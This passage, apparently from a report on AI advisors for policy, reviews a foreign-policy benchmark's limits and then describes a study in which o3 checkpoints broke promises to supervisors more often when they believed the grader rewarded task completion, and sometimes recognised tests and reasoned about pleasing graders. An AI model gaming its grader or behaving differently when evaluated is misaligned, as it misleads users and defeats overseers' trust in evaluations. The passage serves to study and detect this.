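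These scenarios have no correct answers, so the results show that models differ but not which ones give good advice. Escalation is sometimes wise, and some variation in advice between countries may be reasonable, since they have different forces and allies. A stricter test would describe invented countries identically except for their names or political systems. The models tested in *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also several generations old. Agencies would need to repeat the test on whichever model they plan to use, and again after every update.

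### Models that learn what the grader wants

If developers train an advisor to do well on any of these measures, it may learn to please whoever grades it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

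Each copy then faced a task it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy from early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's honesty therefore depended much more than the early copy's on what it believed would earn a good score.

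When the grader rewards what the developer intended, an ordinary test can't distinguish a model that optimizes for its score from one that follows the developer's intent, because both behave the same way. An advisor might challenge users carefully during an evaluation, then flatter them in real use if it predicts that their ratings will decide its score. Højmark and colleagues ran experiments on coding and honesty, using model versions without the safety training that a public model receives, so we don't know how often this would happen with advice.

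Developers could use the same method on an advisor by training one copy to believe that graders reward agreement and another to believe that graders reward accuracy, then asking both for estimates about the same plan. If the estimates differ, the advisor may perform worse in ordinary use than in tests. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler but less reliable, since Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.
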